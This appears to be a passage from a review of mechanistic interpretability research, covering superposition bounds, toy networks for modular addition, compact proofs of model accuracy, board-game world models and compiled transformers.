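### Why computing takes more room than storing

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions. A layer can therefore store d sparse features with a number of neurons proportional to log d. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing d new features takes far more neurons, at least on the order of √(d log d).

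The proof works by counting the possible tasks a layer might have to perform. Suppose a layer must rearrange a million on-or-off features into a specified order. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, and each requires different weights, so for almost every order the weights must hold about log₂(1,000,000!) bits of information, or 18.5 million. At 8 bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights. A layer with as many outputs as inputs needs about 1,520 neurons to have that many weights. Storing the features takes only a small multiple of log₂(1,000,000) neurons, where log₂(1,000,000) is about 20. The same lower bound holds, up to a constant, for computing a chosen list of pairwise ANDs, and it still holds if the network makes mistakes on some inputs.

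Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that do these tasks with about √d × log d neurons, so the bound is close to the best possible. The bound implies that m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features. Before this, no one had ruled out that the number of features could grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which would have made listing all of a network's features hopeless.

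The result assumes that features are on or off, each output has a fixed place in the list, weights have a limited number of bits, and each table of weights is square. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the bound is weaker. The construction also needs very sparse inputs, because its size grows exponentially with the number of features that are on at once. Hänni and colleagues' first method uses fewer neurons than the bound allows, but it compresses only the neurons, not the inputs or outputs.

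### Does training find these solutions?

Theorists chose the weights of these networks by hand, and training may produce different ones. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, typically with 100 inputs, three of them on, and 1,000 neurons. Every neuron in the trained networks read all the inputs, with one of two weights chosen apparently at random (for example, 0.1 or −0.25), whereas each neuron in the method above reads only a small share of them.

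For example, with 0.05 added to each neuron's total, the network can compute whether two inputs, A and B, are both on. Some neurons have the weight 0.1 for both inputs, some have −0.25 for both, and the rest have one of each, in either order. The network adds the values of the first two kinds and subtracts those of the two mixed kinds. If both inputs are off, all four values are 0.05 and cancel. If one is on, the first kind and one mixed kind are at 0.15 and cancel, while the others are at 0. If both are on, only the first kind is active, at 0.25, and multiplying by 4 gives 1. Other inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons. Training produced this arrangement even when there were enough neurons to give each pair of inputs its own.

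Newgas's networks had a large, unrestricted output layer to do the final sums. Braun and colleagues (2025) had proposed a stricter test, in which a network with 50 neurons has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. They meant it as a test case for methods that split a network's weights into meaningful parts. Computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest would give an average loss of 0.083 per active input. The trained network had a lower loss, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

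*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) gives another explanation. Braun and colleagues' network first placed the inputs in random, slightly overlapping directions, and a bypass carried them around the neurons to the output. Because the directions overlapped, a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. To match the target, the neurons had to correct these leaks as well as compute the ReLUs. In effect, the target was ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a table of weights that mixes the inputs.

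The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero and grew, up to a point, as they made M larger. The loss of a network trained with the mixing term rose to that of the 50-function solution as soon as they continued training without the term, so the term did more than help training get started. They did not fully work out how the network used M. A solution they built by hand from M alone had a lower loss than the 50-function solution but did not beat the trained network, which is one reason for the "probably" in their title.

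Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both studies, then found a version that does appear to work. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removes the bypass and trains the network to reduce the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Ten errors of 0.32 add up to about the same total as one error of 1 when squared, but only about a tenth as much when raised to the fourth power. Training therefore penalizes the network much more for ignoring half the functions than for computing all of them fairly well.

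With squared errors, the network still computed 50 functions and ignored the rest. With the errors raised to the fourth power instead, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each input had large positive weights to between five and seven neurons and small negative weights to the others, and each neuron had large positive weights from ten to twelve inputs. An active input switches on its own set of neurons, and the output layer detects which set is active. For every pair of inputs with sets of equal size, the researchers moved the first input's activations onto the second input's neurons. The network's strongest output was always the one for the second input.

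The network makes each active output about 19% too small, which reduces the false signals that reach the other outputs through shared neurons. A description that takes the sets of neurons as given and uses only three numbers reproduced the network with 1.13 times the original loss, compared with 28 times for the 50-function solution. Some details of the weights remain unexplained.

This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and the sets of neurons resemble the random selections in Hänni and colleagues' theory. It is weaker evidence about language models, whose training doesn't use the fourth power of the error. Across 400 small networks, Borobia and colleagues found that fourth-power training produced directions with almost the minimum possible interference for a linear readout, while squared-error training produced 19 to 32 times the minimum.

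Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe another example from about the same time, in which Gibson (2026) trained a network to flag which of its inputs were active, giving the same output however strong the input was. That network also learned a set of neurons for each input, and it outperformed Gibson's hand-built designs. The tasks differ in whether the output depends on the input's strength, but the two independent studies found similar codes, which makes it less likely that either result is an accident of its setup.

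### Connections that do nothing useful

To explain a network, researchers need to know how its features affect one another as well as what the features are. Suppose one layer writes feature A in the direction w, and a later layer reads feature B along the direction r. The effective weight from A to B is the dot product r · w. This weight is nonzero whenever the two directions overlap, even if the connection has no use. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such useless weights interference weights.

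The 2022 storage network is a simple case. It is meant only to copy each feature to itself, so every weight between different features is interference. In the best pentagon, the effective weight between neighbors is 0.42. Someone who saw only the weights could easily mistake this for a real connection.

Olah and colleagues trained two such networks from different random starts, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The useful weights were also larger here. But when the team trained a network to imitate a more complicated set of connections, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small ones no longer worked.

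A more principled test is to remove a weight and see whether the loss rises. This is easy in a toy model, but ten million features in a large model form 100 trillion pairs, too many to test. Olah and colleagues had some success with measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on the data. They described the work as very preliminary and were not sure that someone checking a model for dangerous goals could safely ignore interference weights.

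A follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), found such weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. Of the direct weights from the token "IN" to possible next tokens, the largest favored "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight changed the model's prediction, the prediction got worse.

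The team rewrote the model's 2.9 million weights as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70% of connections that least affected the model's predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01, but still left about 100 million. Nearly half of a random sample of the original connections helped the model on average, so better methods of finding interference would probably not reduce the total much further. Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of features is part of the problem, and that describing the same computation with a better set of features would take far fewer connections.

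## What has been learned from small networks whose task or program is known?

Researchers have tested how far they can understand a network by using arithmetic problems, which have exact solutions, a board game with exact rules, and networks that run an algorithm chosen by a programmer.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means that sums wrap around to 0 after 112. An attention step brings information about both numbers to the position where the answer goes, and a layer of 512 neurons follows.

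The team found that the network places the numbers around a circle. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number. It then combines the two inputs in the way that two trigonometric identities prescribe:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

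cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is highest when c is the correct answer. On an ordinary clock with k = 1, for example, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 at 150. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, and the answers 1 and 3 each score 0.87.

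With 113 hours and k = 1, the neighbors of the correct answer would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1. The network therefore adds up scores from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbors score about −2.

Several tests support this account. The weights from the neurons to the outputs are almost entirely made up of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the team kept only the neuron activity along those ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed that activity and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. They also replaced 433 of the neurons with formulas that each used a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%.

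### What happens before the sudden improvement

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Knowing the algorithm let the team look for it earlier in training. They measured the network's performance with only the five key frequencies kept in its output, and its performance on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Removing the key frequencies should hardly affect a network that had only memorized its examples.

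For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it relied increasingly on the key frequencies, but its accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. That accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network lost its memorized answers. The likely cause is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. The trigonometric solution works with smaller weights than memorization does, and the networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar.

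So the network had learned the general method well before any ordinary test would have revealed it. This result is attractive to anyone worried about sudden new abilities in large models. But the team calculated these measures from frequencies they had found in the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

### One algorithm or two?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that similar networks can learn a different algorithm, which they called the pizza. They called the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found the clock. The clock requires multiplying values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which attention can do. In some networks, they fixed the attention so that it always mixed the two inputs equally. These networks still learned to add modulo 59.

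The pizza algorithm starts by taking the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and 9 and 5 all add up to 2, and their midpoints lie on the line through 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. The algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoints are all at the center.

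A layer of ReLU neurons can find the line without multiplying its inputs. Suppose that a neuron computes ReLU(cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ)), where φ is a fixed angle that differs from neuron to neuron. The sum inside the ReLU equals

2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ).

If the neuron's weight to answer c is cos(wc − 2φ), and the angles φ are spread evenly around the circle, the neurons' contributions add up to a multiple of

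|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center, and the second is the clock's score. The first makes the score weak when the inputs are nearly opposite. Nanda and colleagues had shown what the neurons compute but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how with a formal proof, based on the idea that adding up many neurons at different angles approximates an integral.

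In the networks with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula about 75%. The network was right 33% of the time when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91% of the time when they kept three. The network places the numbers in a different order on each circle, so a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on the others.

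The finding counted against universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar mechanisms. Without universality, interpretability would be much harder, because researchers might have to start again with every new network. Other results raised further problems. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the clock to other operations, including the composition of permutations (ways of reordering a list). Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and reported a different mechanism.

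Two papers from 2025 argue that the disagreement about addition is mostly about the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. This can't work exactly when the modulus is 59 or 113, because those numbers are prime. But a neuron with a given frequency is active for a group of answers close together on that frequency's circle. Each frequency groups the answers differently, and only the correct answer is in the right group for every frequency.

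The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only as log n for a clock with n hours. By the team's formula, six random frequencies on a 113-hour clock have at least a 90% chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than a tenth of the maximum score. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. In experiments with clocks of many sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of hours.

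An abstract algorithm this general could fit networks that differ in important ways. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in the second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, and report that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur in practice. They examined the totals that neurons compute before the ReLU, including those in networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed clock and the supposed pizza, the totals for one frequency formed the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. Across 703 networks, those with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure.

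That is strong evidence that the two kinds of network share their first step, but it is less clear that they are the same throughout. Zhong and colleagues' measure of how much the scores depend on the distance between the inputs had clearly separated their two example networks, and the large comparison assumes that every neuron adds one wave in *a* to one wave in *b*. Still, the circles are well established. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same use of sines and cosines in a network that reads its inputs one after another, and confirmed by changing the weights that the frequencies matter.

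Several teams argued for more than two years over how a one-layer network does modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. Each had good evidence for its account. But evidence such as "this formula explains most of the variation" can support several accounts at once, so some researchers have looked for a stricter standard.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a good explanation of a network should make it possible to prove, with little computation, that the network is accurate. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had attention but no neuron layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

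The network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if the largest number is 50, a 40 in the same list gets less than 1/200,000 as much attention.

The obvious proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible lists, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A shorter proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. Suppose a list ends in 20 and also contains 50, 5 and 9. The network must be right on this list if it is right on every list that ends in 20 and contains only 50, 20 and 5, and on every list that ends in 20 and contains only 50, 20 and 9. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. This took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95%.

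The shortest useful proofs also relied on the attention pattern. They treated all sufficiently small numbers as one case and assumed the worst possible outcome for that case. These proofs took about two million operations, but the best guaranteed only 70% accuracy.

The team tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally left less of the network unexplained. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee also tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for the disputed networks that compose permutations and perform related operations. A more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for the same length of proof. Both results support the hypothesis that Open Philanthropy wanted to test on new networks, and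 the second shows how a proof could help settle a dispute between explanations.

Noise makes it difficult to turn an explanation into a short proof. An explanation leaves out many small weights that seem to do nothing, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that their effects add up in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues could approximate the combined effect of several tables of weights quite accurately. When they approximated each table separately, which takes less computation, the possible error grew so much that the proof guaranteed nothing. There may be no short explanation of why such errors usually cancel. If so, even a correct understanding of a large network would not yield a short proof.

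*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applied the approach to a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. It describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers many layers with a single list of features. The method gave meaningful limits on the error within a single layer of neurons, but no meaningful guarantee for the whole model.

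Much of the error arises where several features affect the same neuron. If one feature contributes 2 and another contributes −1, the neuron's value is ReLU(1) = 1, but treating the features separately gives ReLU(2) + ReLU(−1) = 2. The researchers added a penalty for such interactions when training the crosscoder. Keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in one layer then preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty.

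### Networks that learn a board

Researchers study arithmetic networks to find out what algorithm they learned, but they have used board games to test whether a network that sees only a record of moves also represents the position on the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, known as Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from random legal games of Othello, in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. It learned to predict legal next moves almost without error.

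The team trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, but probes with a hidden layer were wrong on about 2%. To test whether the network used this information, the team changed the activations until the probe read a different board. The network's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached it.

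*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes had failed because of the labels. The first team knew the full state of the board but labeled discs black or white, while the network represents them as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). If "mine" is 1 and "yours" is −1, and black's turn is 1 and white's is −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is 1, and a linear formula can't compute that product. With the labels changed to "mine" and "yours", linear probes read the board accurately.

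In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Adam Karvonen (2024) found a linear representation of the board in a network trained on the text of chess games. The network's activations also encoded an estimate of the players' skill, and pushing them toward higher skill made the network win up to 2.6 times as often. Karvonen and colleagues later used chess and Othello networks to score sparse autoencoders by checking whether their features matched facts such as "there is a knight on f3". The autoencoders recovered much of the board but did worse than linear probes, which have the advantage of being trained on the correct labels.

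None of this shows that the network has a single coherent procedure for updating the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), by Karvonen and others, found many neurons that seem to follow narrow rules, such as changing particular squares when a certain move follows a certain pattern. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested what Othello networks had learned about the board by training them further to output all of it. The boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards tended to allow the same next moves as the right ones. The networks seem to have learned only as much about the board as their task required, which is less than the full position.

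### Networks built to run a program

A researcher who writes the algorithm a network runs can check an interpretation against every step. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) made this possible with *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own dimensions. Attention carries out the operations that combine positions, and neurons carry out the operations at a single position.

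For example, one program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One step marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention step averages the marks. After "x, a, x, b", the result is 0.5. In the compiled network, anyone can look up which dimension holds the marks and which holds the average.

However, compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Their variables don't overlap, so a method could work on them but fail on networks with superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) created *InterpBench* to narrow this gap. They assigned each step of a known algorithm to a component of a transformer, such as a group of neurons, and then trained the weights. During training, they ran the network on two inputs and copied one component's activations from the second run into the first. The network was trained to give the answer that the algorithm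 would give if the corresponding step had received the second input. If the component had no assigned step, the network was trained to keep its answer unchanged. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the algorithm is still known.

Open Philanthropy wanted more benchmarks of this kind but criticized InterpBench for giving each part of the algorithm its own component. A method can therefore get a perfect score just by identifying which components matter, and it gets no credit for being able to separate two calculations inside the same component. The funder suggested training each network to carry out many algorithms at once and letting training determine as much of the internal structure as possible. This would make the networks more like language models, but the experimenter would be less certain of the right answer, knowing what each network computes but not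 exactly where.
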